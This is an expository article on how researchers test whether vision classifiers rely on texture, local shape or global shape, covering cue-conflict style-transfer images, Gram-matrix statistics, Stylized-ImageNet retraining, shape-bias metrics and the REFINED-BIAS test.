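# Controlled Stimulus Tests for Shortcut Reliance in Vision Classifiers

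## Local statistics, spatial arrangement and what a test must separate

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "tabby cat" or "airplane". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A correct answer doesn't show how the network reached it. A photograph of a cat contains fur, two pointed ears, an outline and often a sofa, and any of these properties, which researchers call cues, can carry information about the category. To find out which cues a network uses, researchers build controlled stimuli, which are images with one cue altered and the others unchanged, so that a changed answer points to the altered cue. They often show the same images to people.

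The best-known dispute in this field is about shape and texture in convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, and Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Both groups tested ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. Much of their disagreement comes from differences in what they counted as shape and which quantity they measured.

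### Training and scoring a classifier

ImageNet's standard version has 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. For each training image, the network outputs one number per category. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1, and the training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If the network assigns "tabby cat" a probability of 0.5 for a picture of a tabby, the loss is 0.69. If it assigns 0.99, the loss is 0.01. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights (ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million) to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. The loss does not specify which cue the network should use.

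Researchers score the network on photographs it did not train on. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's most probable category is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among its five most probable. Geirhos and colleagues reported 76.1% top-1 and 92.9% top-5 accuracy for a standard ResNet-50.

### How much of the image a network combines

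A CNN applies small filters to an image. In VGG-19, a CNN used in much of the work on texture, each filter covers 3×3 positions. It multiplies the values there by its weights and sums them. Repeating this at every position produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies 3×3 filters to those maps, and pooling layers merge each 2×2 block into one value, so the receptive field, the region of the original image that can affect a single value, grows with depth. In VGG-19 it is 3 pixels wide after the first convolutional layer, 5 after the second, 124 after the fourth pooling layer and 268 after the fifth. Since 268 pixels is wider than the usual 224-pixel input, a deep CNN can combine evidence from the whole image.

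A network can reach high accuracy on ImageNet without relating distant parts of an image. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields never exceed 9, 17 or 33 pixels, so they cannot use any relation between distant parts. Geirhos and colleagues list top-5 ImageNet accuracies of 70.0%, 80.3% and 86.4% for these three versions. The last figure is only 6.5 points below that of the unrestricted network, so high accuracy on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that a network uses how parts fit together.

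A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then update each patch's list with a weighted mixture of all the patches' lists, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. An extra list, the class token, gathers information in the same way and is used to produce the final answer. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes one such network, DINOv2-B/14, which divides a 224-pixel image into a 16×16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. Opposite corners of the image can interact in the first attention layer, whereas a CNN needs many layers before they can. How a given ViT uses the interactions its architecture allows depends on its training.

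### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual statement of the problem, defining a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when the test conditions change. The phenomenon had older names, including "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", and the paper's contribution was to treat these as a single problem.

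"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new images with the same arrangement very well, but its accuracy falls to chance when the experimenters break the link between location and category, because it had learned the objects' location rather than their shape. At least three rules fit the training data, since the images can be classified by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three rules also give the right answers on a test set from the same source, so such a test cannot separate them. An image with a moon in a star's place separates the location rule from the other two. The shortcut also depends on the architecture. The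 network in the example was fully connected, and the paper notes that a convolutional network's design would have kept it from using location.

Real classifiers have relied on similar shortcuts. One that seemed to recognise cows failed on cows at the beach, because grass had predicted the label in training. Another appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

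Texture fits this pattern less well. Fur is a property of cats, whereas being in the corner of the frame has nothing to do with being a star, and a rule based on fur will keep working as long as cats have fur. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". "Shortcut" can therefore mean a cue that fails when conditions change or one that the task was not meant to test. Evidence that a network uses texture does not by itself show that texture is a shortcut in either sense.

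### Local summary statistics and the Gram matrix

To separate texture from arrangement, an experimenter needs a description of an image that leaves arrangement out. Local summary statistics do this: they are averages over the image of what small regions contain, with no record of where each thing was. The share of a picture that vertical edges cover is a simple example. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a much richer set, which they used to generate new samples of a given texture, and it has become the common currency of this literature. They pass an image through VGG-19 and take the feature maps of a layer. Write F_i(x) for the value of feature map i at position x. The Gram matrix of that layer has the entries

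G_ij = Σ_x F_i(x) F_j(x).

A diagonal entry G_ii measures how strongly feature i occurs in the image overall. An off-diagonal entry G_ij measures how strongly features i and j occur together in the same places. Dividing by the number of positions would turn each sum into an average. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still uses this formula and also describes it as a summary that discards spatial information.

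Take two feature maps with four positions each, F_1 = (1, 0, 2, 0) and F_2 = (0, 1, 1, 0). Then

- G_11 = 1·1 + 0·0 + 2·2 + 0·0 = 5
- G_22 = 0·0 + 1·1 + 1·1 + 0·0 = 2
- G_12 = 1·0 + 0·1 + 2·1 + 0·0 = 2

Rearranging the positions of both maps together, so that the third comes first, then the first, the fourth and the second, gives F_1 = (2, 1, 0, 0) and F_2 = (1, 0, 0, 1). The sums are again 5, 2 and 2. Any rearrangement leaves them unchanged if it is applied to both maps, because each entry is a sum over positions and the order of terms does not affect a sum. If F_2 alone is rearranged to (1, 0, 0, 1), G_12 falls from 2 to 1, because the features now coincide at the first position instead of the third.

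Shuffling the pixels of a photograph can change its Gram matrix. The matrix is invariant to shuffling positions in the feature maps, but each feature value depends on a small region of pixels. For example, a feature might subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and set negative results to zero. On a row of four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1), its values are (0, 1, 0), which mark one edge, and its Gram entry is 1. Shuffling the pixels to (0, 1, 0, 1) creates a second edge, so the values become (1, 0, 1) and the Gram entry becomes 2. Moving whole patches changes the Gram matrix less, because only features near the seams change value.

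For the same reason, a Gram matrix discards spatial arrangement only above a certain size. When Gatys and colleagues applied their method to an ordinary photograph, it scrambled the image but kept local regions intact, and these regions grew as they matched deeper layers. The deepest they matched was the fourth pooling layer, where one value can depend on a region 124 pixels wide. The method also keeps some absolute position. A yellow box in the bottom left corner of a source image appeared near the same corner in the generated ones, apparently because some feature maps respond only along the image borders.

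They trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrix of the fifth pooling layer and reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, against 88.6% for the full network. The classifier could evidently identify objects without the positions of that layer's features. But each of those features has a receptive field wider than the input image, so a single value may already reflect how parts were arranged, and the result does not show that arrangement is dispensable.

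### Texture, local shape and global shape

In these tests, texture means a repeating surface pattern that local summary statistics describe well, such as elephant skin, knitted wool or gravel. Global shape is the form of the whole object and depends on spatial configuration, the arrangement of parts relative to one another. Few researchers disagree about either. Local shape falls between the two and consists of edges, corners and small parts, such as an ear, a wheel or a door handle, taken without their place in the whole. An ear looks like shape because it has a contour, but it behaves like texture in an experiment because it is small enough for local statistics to capture.

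Research groups differ on whether local shape counts as shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere, and noted that such a region can contain local shapes. For example, they treated many bottles side by side as a texture, though a single bottle is an object, and included images of this kind in their texture stimuli. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, count any geometric structure that does not repeat as shape, whether large or small. They illustrate this with an iPod and a comic book, which share a rectangular outline but differ in their inner parts. Burgert and colleagues also classify part-level form as shape. Doshi and colleagues instead compare images that contain the same sixteen patches in a different order, so everything inside a patch, including any small part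 that fits there, counts as local texture.

Burgert and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained CNNs depend heavily on local shape, and they suggest that earlier reports of texture bias may have picked up this same dependence. The conclusion drawn from their results depends on whether local shape is classed as shape or as a local cue. A reader who groups small parts with texture as local cues can accept all their measurements and still conclude that these networks make little use of the whole form.

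### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

The verb "use" can also cause confusion. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, distinguish preference from reliance. Preference is which cue determines the classification when cues conflict, while reliance is how much successful recognition of ordinary images depends on a cue. Sensitivity is weaker than either and means only that changing the cue changes the network's response.

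A hypothetical classifier shows how much these can differ. Suppose it separates cats from elephants by computing the score 3t + s, where t is +1 for cat texture and −1 for elephant texture, and s is +1 for cat shape and −1 for elephant shape. Either value is 0 when an experimenter has removed that cue. A positive score means "cat". An early layer also records the animal's colour, but colour has zero weight in the score.

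For a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, this classifier's score is −3 + 1 = −2, and its answer is "elephant". The answer follows texture in every such conflict, so the preference for texture is total. Removing texture from an ordinary cat image leaves a score of 0 + 1 = 1, which still gives "cat", so accuracy does not fall. Removing shape instead leaves a score of 3, also "cat". A removal test therefore finds no reliance on texture, even though texture decides every conflict, because shape alone is enough for the correct answer. Replacing the cat's shape with an elephant's while keeping the fur lowers the score from 4 to 2. If a logistic function converts scores to probabilities, the probability of "cat" falls from 98% to 88%, so the classifier is sensitive to shape even though its answer does not change. It is not sensitive to colour, although colour can be decoded perfectly from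 the early layer.

The published measures have the same gaps. Kim and colleagues point out that a model which identifies the shape in 8% of conflict images and the texture in 2% has the same shape-to-texture ratio as one with 80% and 20%, though the second responds to both cues far more strongly. A preference score can also rise because a model has become worse at identifying texture without becoming better at identifying shape. Reliance scores are ambiguous for a different reason. Jiang and colleagues stress that a drop in accuracy reflects both how much the model depended on the cue and how much the alteration damaged the image.

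The colour in the invented example stands for information that is present in a network but plays no part in its answer. Islam, Kowal and colleagues objected in *Shape or Texture* (2021) that earlier experiments had examined only the final output and so could not show what the inner layers encode. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had already measured this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They froze two trained CNNs, fed them images whose shape and texture belonged to different categories, and trained linear classifiers to read either the shape or the texture from a layer's activations. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. In the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early CNN, the classifiers recovered shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. The figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture just before the last pooling step of ResNet-50.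 Yet when the networks' own answers matched either the shape or the texture category, they matched shape only 37.5% of the time for AlexNet and 28.4% for ResNet-50. The linear classifiers also recovered shape less accurately nearer the output, which suggests that the last stages discard much of the shape information. A linear classifier's success shows only that the information is available in that layer.

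### Giving people and models the same choices

Most comparisons with people follow the trial design in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017). A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to fix the participant's gaze, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds and a mask of random noise for another 200. The participant has 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as bear, bottle or car, and has to guess if unsure. A missing click counts as an error. The brief exposure and the mask serve to limit feedback from higher visual areas of the brain to lower ones, because the networks in the comparison pass information in one direction only.

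Such a trial measures what people recognise at a glance, which is less than they could with more time. When participants in the colour experiment saw a cat, they clicked "cat" 77.5% of the time and "dog" 11.7%. The networks did better than people on these undistorted colour images. The response screen also matters. The original showed an icon for each category, and Burgert and colleagues worried that icons that resemble silhouettes would steer people towards shape, so they replaced them with written names in alphabetical order and added a "not clear" button.

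A model trained on ImageNet has 1,000 outputs, while the participant has 16 buttons. The 2017 study used WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog, to match outputs to the 16 categories on the buttons. The experimenters ignored every output outside those categories and took the category of the most probable remaining output as the model's answer. Burgert and colleagues instead added up the probabilities of all outputs within a category and required a total above 0.5 for a correct answer. The two rules can disagree. If a model gives 0.30 to "tabby cat" and 0.04 to each of fifteen dog breeds, the first rule returns "cat" and the second returns "dog", with a total of 0.60. The choice may matter little in practice, since Burgert and colleagues report nearly identical profiles when they took the highest-scoring category instead.

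Kim and colleagues raise a more serious objection to restricting the choices at all. If a model's first three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit is not on the list, the experimenter records "cat" and credits the model with a recognition it did not make. On the images of the 2018 study, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape category 4% of the time and the texture category 21% when all outputs counted. With the restricted list, the averages were 20% and 30%. Among answers that matched either category, the share matching shape therefore rises from about 16% to 40% through the change in scoring alone. However, people in the trial face the same restriction, so a participant who thinks "rabbit" also has to click on something else. The restricted score is therefore suitable for comparing models with people, while the full score better shows what a model does by itself.

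Researchers have built six main kinds of test on this basis:

| Design | What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Pairs the shape of one category with the texture of another | Both cues are present in every image | Preference |
| Matched-statistics images | Arrangement | Local summary statistics | Sensitivity to arrangement |
| Altered silhouettes and outlines | The placing of parts, or the fine detail of the contour | The absence of surface texture, plus either the parts or the overall form | Sensitivity to global or local shape |
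| Same-patch pairs | The order of the patches, and with it the object | The content of every patch | Ability to use arrangement |
| Cue suppression | The strength of one cue | The label and, as far as possible, the other cues | Reliance |
| Training on known cues | Which cues predict the label in training | The network's design and the test images | Which cues training picks up |

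## Images whose shape and texture belong to different categories

In a cue-conflict image, the shape comes from one category and the texture from another, so a classifier's answer indicates whether it relied on shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues built the test set that most later studies of this kind have used. Its 1,280 images combine the shapes and textures of 16 everyday categories. The best-known example is a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and a patch of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. It labelled the combined image "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its next two guesses were indri, a kind of lemur, and black swan.

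### How style transfer makes a conflict image

Geirhos and colleagues made these images with neural style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016 as an extension of their texture synthesis method. It needs two pictures, a content image (the cat) and a style image (the elephant skin), and a trained CNN to extract features from both. An optimiser then adjusts the pixels of a third image, step by step, to reduce a sum of two terms. In simplified form, the sum is

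L = α Σ_i Σ_x (F_i(x) − P_i(x))² + β Σ_ij (G_ij − A_ij)².

F_i(x) is the value of feature map i at position x for the image under construction, and P_i(x) is the same value for the content image. G is the Gram matrix of the image under construction, A is the Gram matrix of the style image, and α and β set the weight of each term.

The content term compares features position by position, while the style term ignores position. Suppose a content image has the feature maps (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the style image has the same Gram matrix. Rearranging the positions in both maps in the same way, to give (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), leaves the style term at 0 but raises the content term from 0 to 10. To keep the sum small, an image therefore needs features where the cat has them and local statistics like those of elephant skin. Shape here is whatever the CNN's features encode at each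 position, and texture is whatever the Gram matrix captures, including colour and small contours; the formula does not define either as people understand them.

The source pictures were 160 photographs of objects, ten per category, and 48 textures, three per category. Geirhos and colleagues chose objects on a white background because style transfer works better on them. They also replaced any source picture that one of their four test networks misclassified, so that errors on the combined images could not come from a network failing to recognise the source. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of the 1,280 images, the shape and texture belong to the same category, which leaves 1,200 images with conflicting cues for the analysis.

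### Nine experiments with people and four networks

The study included 48,560 trials with 97 people, each of whom took part in only one experiment. Every trial followed the laboratory's 2017 design.

| Images | Instruction | People | Images per person | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | Neutral | 5 | 160 | 772 ms |
| The same photographs in greyscale | Neutral | 5 | 160 | 811 ms |
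| Textures alone | Neutral | 5 | 48 | 769 ms |
| Black silhouettes | Neutral | 10 | 160 | 861 ms |
| Edge drawings | Neutral | 10 | 160 | 791 ms |
| Style-transfer conflicts | Neutral | 10 | 1,280 | 828 ms |
| Style-transfer conflicts | Click the shape category | 10 | 1,280 | 827 ms |
| Style-transfer conflicts | Click the texture category | 10 | 1,280 | 942 ms |
| Silhouettes filled with a texture | Neutral | 32 | 160 | 881 ms |

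People and networks recognised almost all of the colour photographs, the greyscale versions and the textures. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings, which keep only the lines where brightness changes sharply. Neither result alone shows that the networks depended on texture. They had trained on photographs and had never processed a black shape on a white page, and CNNs tend to fail when the statistics of an image differ strongly from those of their training images, a problem called domain shift. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to reduce this problem, since a stylised picture looks more like a photograph than a line drawing does.

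They summarised the answers to the conflict images as a shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape category, and N_texture is the number that match the texture category. People who received the neutral instruction had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These figures describe networks from 2012 to 2015, and researchers have since changed both the architectures and the training. Geirhos and colleagues found the same pattern in a much deeper network, a much wider one, a very compact one, and a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images instead of ImageNet.

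The score excludes answers that match neither category. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested their own ResNet-50 on the same images, and 11.7% of its answers matched the shape while 48.4% matched the texture. The resulting shape bias of 19.5% excludes about 40% of the answers. The ratio also does not measure how well a model recognises either cue. In the example from Kim and colleagues, the shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 for the weaker model and 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8 for the stronger one.

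The two experiments with altered instructions checked whether people had taken the task to be about shape. Telling participants to click the shape category barely changed their answers or response times. Telling them to ignore the shape and click the texture category lowered their shape bias only to about 70% and increased the median response time by 114 milliseconds compared with the neutral instruction. People evidently found it hard to ignore the shape, though part of the difficulty may have been that they could not recognize some of the textures.

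For the last control, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object instead of using style transfer. For example, a cat's silhouette on a white background was filled with a photograph of elephant skin. People again answered mostly with the shape, and the networks' texture bias was weaker than on the stylised images. Geirhos and colleagues considered these images harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less cleanly. However, the weaker bias matters for a later criticism because the texture did not cover the background in these images.

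### Retraining on Stylized-ImageNet

If training on ImageNet favours texture, a network trained on images with uninformative texture should learn something else. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet picture has the style of a randomly chosen painting from a collection of 79,434. Optimising each of more than a million images separately would have taken far too long, so they used AdaIN, a faster method. It rescales each feature map of the photograph to match the mean and spread of the corresponding map of the painting, and a second network turns the result back into an image. Using AdaIN also meant that the training images and the conflict images came from different procedures, so a network could not pass the test by adapting to the quirks of one of them.

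Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The resulting model's top-5 accuracy on held-out stylised images was 79.0%, against 16.4% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. BagNets trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached only 10.0% with 9-pixel receptive fields and 48.9% with 33-pixel fields, far below their accuracies on ordinary ImageNet. These results confirmed that the stylised task needs more than local evidence. ResNet-50's architecture therefore does not require it to classify by texture.

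The retrained network also reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs without further training on them, which Geirhos and colleagues took as evidence that shape-based features transfer well. They had started the retraining from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet because this gave better results, so the accuracy is less striking than it looks.

### Training choices that change the score

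Stylised paintings are an extreme intervention, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith looked for ordinary training choices with the same effect. They first tested random cropping, a standard step in which the network trains on a randomly chosen part of each picture, covering 8% to 100% of its area. A small crop may show a patch of fur and half an ear, so the fur remains a good guide to the label but the outline becomes unreliable. Replacing random crops with central ones raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4% and of AlexNet from 28.2% to 37.5%.

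They then added distortions that resemble natural variation in viewing conditions. Colour distortion, blur and noise each raised ResNet-50's shape bias by 6 to 11 points, and the effects added up. Shape bias reached 62.2% when training combined all three with crops of at least 64% of the picture, applied the distortions more often and lasted three times as long. Shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of all images and texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%, so the higher score reflected a real gain in shape recognition, but ImageNet top-1 accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

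The training objective had a smaller effect, and the ratio can mislead because it rises when a network recognizes texture less well, even if it recognizes shape no better. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained one ResNet-50 to detect whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, then froze its convolutional layers and trained a classifier on top. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a network trained on category labels. But it identified the shape in 14.2% of the images, hardly more than the other network's 13.5%, and the texture in only 29.8%, against 48.2%. Nearly all of the ten-point difference in shape bias therefore came from worse texture recognition. SimCLR, which trains a network to give two distorted versions of the same picture similar representations, produced a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained on ordinary labels with the same distortions reached 40.4%,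 which suggests that the distortions mattered more than the objective.

Changing the architecture gave mixed results. A ResNet-50 with local attention in place of every convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of the convolutional version. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%. In Kim and colleagues' tests, size alone also made little difference within one family, with a shape bias of 23.7% for ResNet-18 and 29.4% for the much deeper ResNet-152. Across all their CNNs, however, shape bias ranged from about 5% for a BagNet to 50% for InceptionV3. All these comparisons used ImageNet training, so they do not show what happens when the training data grow along with the model.

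### Language supervision, prompts and more recent models

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested the conflict images on vision language models, which connect an image encoder to a large language model and answer questions in text. The models either chose from the 16 category names, listed as lettered options, or wrote a short description, which another program matched to a category. The average shape bias was 61.6% with the options and 63.9% with the descriptions. With the options, individual models ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. All therefore chose the shape more often than the texture, but their shape bias was well below the 96% measured in humans.

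The language model does not seem to be the main reason for the higher shape bias. Many of these systems use an encoder from CLIP, a family of networks trained to match pictures with their captions, and a CLIP vision transformer with no language model attached already had a shape bias of about 60%. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven systems with their own encoders. Only four differences were statistically significant, two increases and two decreases, and the largest was 9.5 points. CLIP differs from the 2018 networks in architecture and training data as well as in its use of captions, so its higher score cannot be attributed to language alone. Earlier work that Gavrikov and colleagues cite found that training with captions raised the shape bias of vision transformers but not that of CNNs.

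Changing the prompt changed the shape bias without any retraining. In InternVL-Chat 1.1, the model most responsive to prompts, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the wording, while the share of answers that matched either cue barely changed. A second language model wrote the prompts that most increased texture answers, revising them using the resulting scores as feedback. It optimised them on the test images, so they show only that such prompts exist. Prompts moved models towards texture more easily than towards shape, since a neutral question already gave much the same result as one about shape. For three models, Gavrikov and colleagues could also read the probability of each option, and nearly all of it usually fell on a single cue. In one of these models, the second most probable answer was the category of the other cue in only 17.7% of cases.

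The same prompt experiment suggests that a model's "preference" is less fixed than the term implies, because the score depends on the question as well as the images. People's scores also depend on the question, though less than the word "ignore" in their instructions might suggest. The commercial systems in the study included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which newer models have since replaced, so its figures reflect the field around early 2024. GPT-4V was an outlier with a stronger texture bias, and it refused to answer about a tenth of the questions. The only models Gavrikov and colleagues knew of that reached human levels of shape bias were classifiers built from image generators.

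Researchers still use the conflict images in 2026, though some now describe the results more cautiously. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tested classifiers trained on event data through distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. Their answers, which had favored texture, moved close to the range of human answers. The paper calls this a shift in preference and, citing Burgert and colleagues, does not claim that the classifiers depended less on texture.

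### Shape bias and robustness

The title of the 2018 study also claims that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". The evidence came from several versions of ResNet-50. The version with Stylized-ImageNet training did better than the ordinary one on almost every distortion in the laboratory's own set, including noise and low contrast, but not on blur. Geirhos and colleagues also reported results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of image damage such as noise, fog and compression. Kim and colleagues later measured the shape bias of two of these networks, because the original study's main comparison had not included those figures. The table combines the two sets of results. A lower mean corruption error is better.

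| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22% | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 37% | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet again | 23% | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network with by far the highest shape bias was slightly less robust on this benchmark than the ordinary one. The most robust network had a moderate shape bias and had trained on both kinds of image. The network in the last row, which Geirhos and colleagues named Shape-ResNet, had the best ImageNet accuracy and was better at locating objects. Its shape bias, however, was practically the same as an ordinary ResNet-50's. Varied training data would explain these results at least as well as a preference for shape would.

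Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested whether shape bias itself explains the robustness gained from training on stylised images. They compared networks trained on stylised images with networks trained on edge maps, which keep an object's shape but remove its texture. Both kinds of training raised shape bias, but only stylised images considerably improved robustness. Edge maps did not help consistently. Stylisation may therefore work as data augmentation by exposing the network to varied textures, with the higher shape bias as a by-product.

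In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Networks with higher shape bias had lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, with no significant outliers. On other benchmarks, networks with adversarial training, which adds small perturbations computed to fool the network to the training images, often followed a different trend from the rest. No single bias in the study, including shape bias, predicted generalisation across all the benchmarks.

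Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had found the opposite relation among 16 networks with different architectures and the same training settings, where a higher shape bias went with higher ImageNet accuracy. Kim and colleagues reproduced both trends on the same conflict images. The sign of the correlation depends on whether the networks differ in architecture or in training method. Better architectures tend to recognise more shapes, while many training methods that raise the shape bias lose some of the texture information that helps on ImageNet. A correlation from one kind of comparison therefore can't be used to predict how raising the shape bias would affect a particular network's accuracy.

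### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues object that the texture in these images also carries colour and pieces of contour. Some texture sources showed many copies of an object, so when an image combines the shape of a boat with the texture of chairs, a network may answer "chair" because of the shape of a chair leg. Kim and colleagues found supporting evidence when they compared how well networks recognised each category in different kinds of image. Performance on the stylised textures was partly correlated with performance on silhouettes and edge drawings. Performance on the stylised shapes correlated with performance on edge drawings but not silhouettes, so even the shape cue seems to reflect contours more than the overall outline.

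Their next objection is that the texture covers more of the image than the object does. Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, including the background, so in one example clock faces fill the sky around an airplane. A CNN like ResNet-50 averages its final features over all positions, so a texture that appears everywhere contributes at more positions than an object in the middle. The 2018 results with filled silhouettes fit this objection, since the networks' texture bias was weaker when the background stayed white. However, they do not isolate the effect of area, because cutting the texture to the object's shape also gives the object a sharper outline.

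Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) based a redesigned test on filled silhouettes in *A developmentally-inspired examination of shape versus texture bias in machines*. According to Kim and colleagues, this design gives more control over the balance between shape and texture, but it leaves out the local shape inside the outline, and its result is still a ratio. Kim and colleagues also applied the test to networks with five kinds of training, four of which they expected to favour shape, and none differed significantly from an ordinary ResNet-50. They regard this as a failure of the test, but it could equally mean that the training made networks better at using inner contours without making them more likely to follow an outline.

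Burgert and colleagues also question the human results because the response screen used silhouette-like icons. The icons probably do not explain the whole effect, because participants explicitly told to click the texture still chose the shape more often. A larger problem is that people often cannot recognise the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the conflict images, and the participants identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Almost everyone had recognised the original texture photographs, so the style transfer seems to have made the textures harder to recognise. Participants who cannot recognise a texture have little choice but to answer with the shape, so the human figure of 96% reflects both a preference for shape and the difficulty of recognising the textures.

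Later groups have replicated the basic measurement from 2018, obtaining shape biases of about 20% to 22% for a standard ResNet-50 on these images, while people answer overwhelmingly with the shape. The finding that training data can reverse the networks' preference is also well supported, since both Stylized-ImageNet and ordinary distortions did so without a change of architecture. The size of the difference between people and networks is less certain, because the two cues were not equally visible to them. The conflict images cannot support the conclusion that CNNs recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture, because shape and texture agree in a photograph. Burgert and colleagues later measured how much networks rely on each cue by suppressing one at a time.

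### REFINED-BIAS and the use of isolated cues

Kim and colleagues responded with REFINED-BIAS, a test that presents shape and texture in separate images instead of mixing them. Geirhos and colleagues had avoided presenting each cue alone because of domain shift. To make a shape image, a program separates the object from its background, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from the boundary, and rearranges them so that no grid is visible. Kim and colleagues removed faulty images by hand, although the main results stayed the same when they skipped this step. The 6,000 source pictures come from 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and cheetah.

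They replaced the ratio of correct answers with two separate scores. For each shape image, they rank all of the model's outputs from most to least probable and note the rank r of the correct label. The shape sensitivity is the average of 1/r over the N shape images:

Shape-Sens = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

Texture sensitivity uses the same formula on the texture images. If the correct label ranks first, second and hundredth on three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.50. Plain accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts second and hundredth place equally as errors. Ranking all the outputs also avoids the distortion caused by a restricted list of categories. The preference score is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity.

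The new images are much easier to recognise than the older conflict images. Of 88 participants, 66 saw the new images and 22 saw the conflict images. Those who saw the new images named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly. Kim and colleagues also measured agreement between participants using Fleiss' kappa, (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. For textures, it was 0.80 on the new images and 0.29 on the conflict images. For shapes, it was 0.98 and 0.73. Some of the improvement must come from the task itself, since participants had to find two categories in each conflict image but only one in each new image.

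ImageNet-trained CNNs also did better on the new images. With all outputs counted, they correctly classified 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images on average, compared with 4% for shape and 21% for texture in the conflict images. Domain shift is evidently a smaller obstacle here than it was for the silhouettes and edge drawings of 2018, though it may still account for some of the errors on the shape images.

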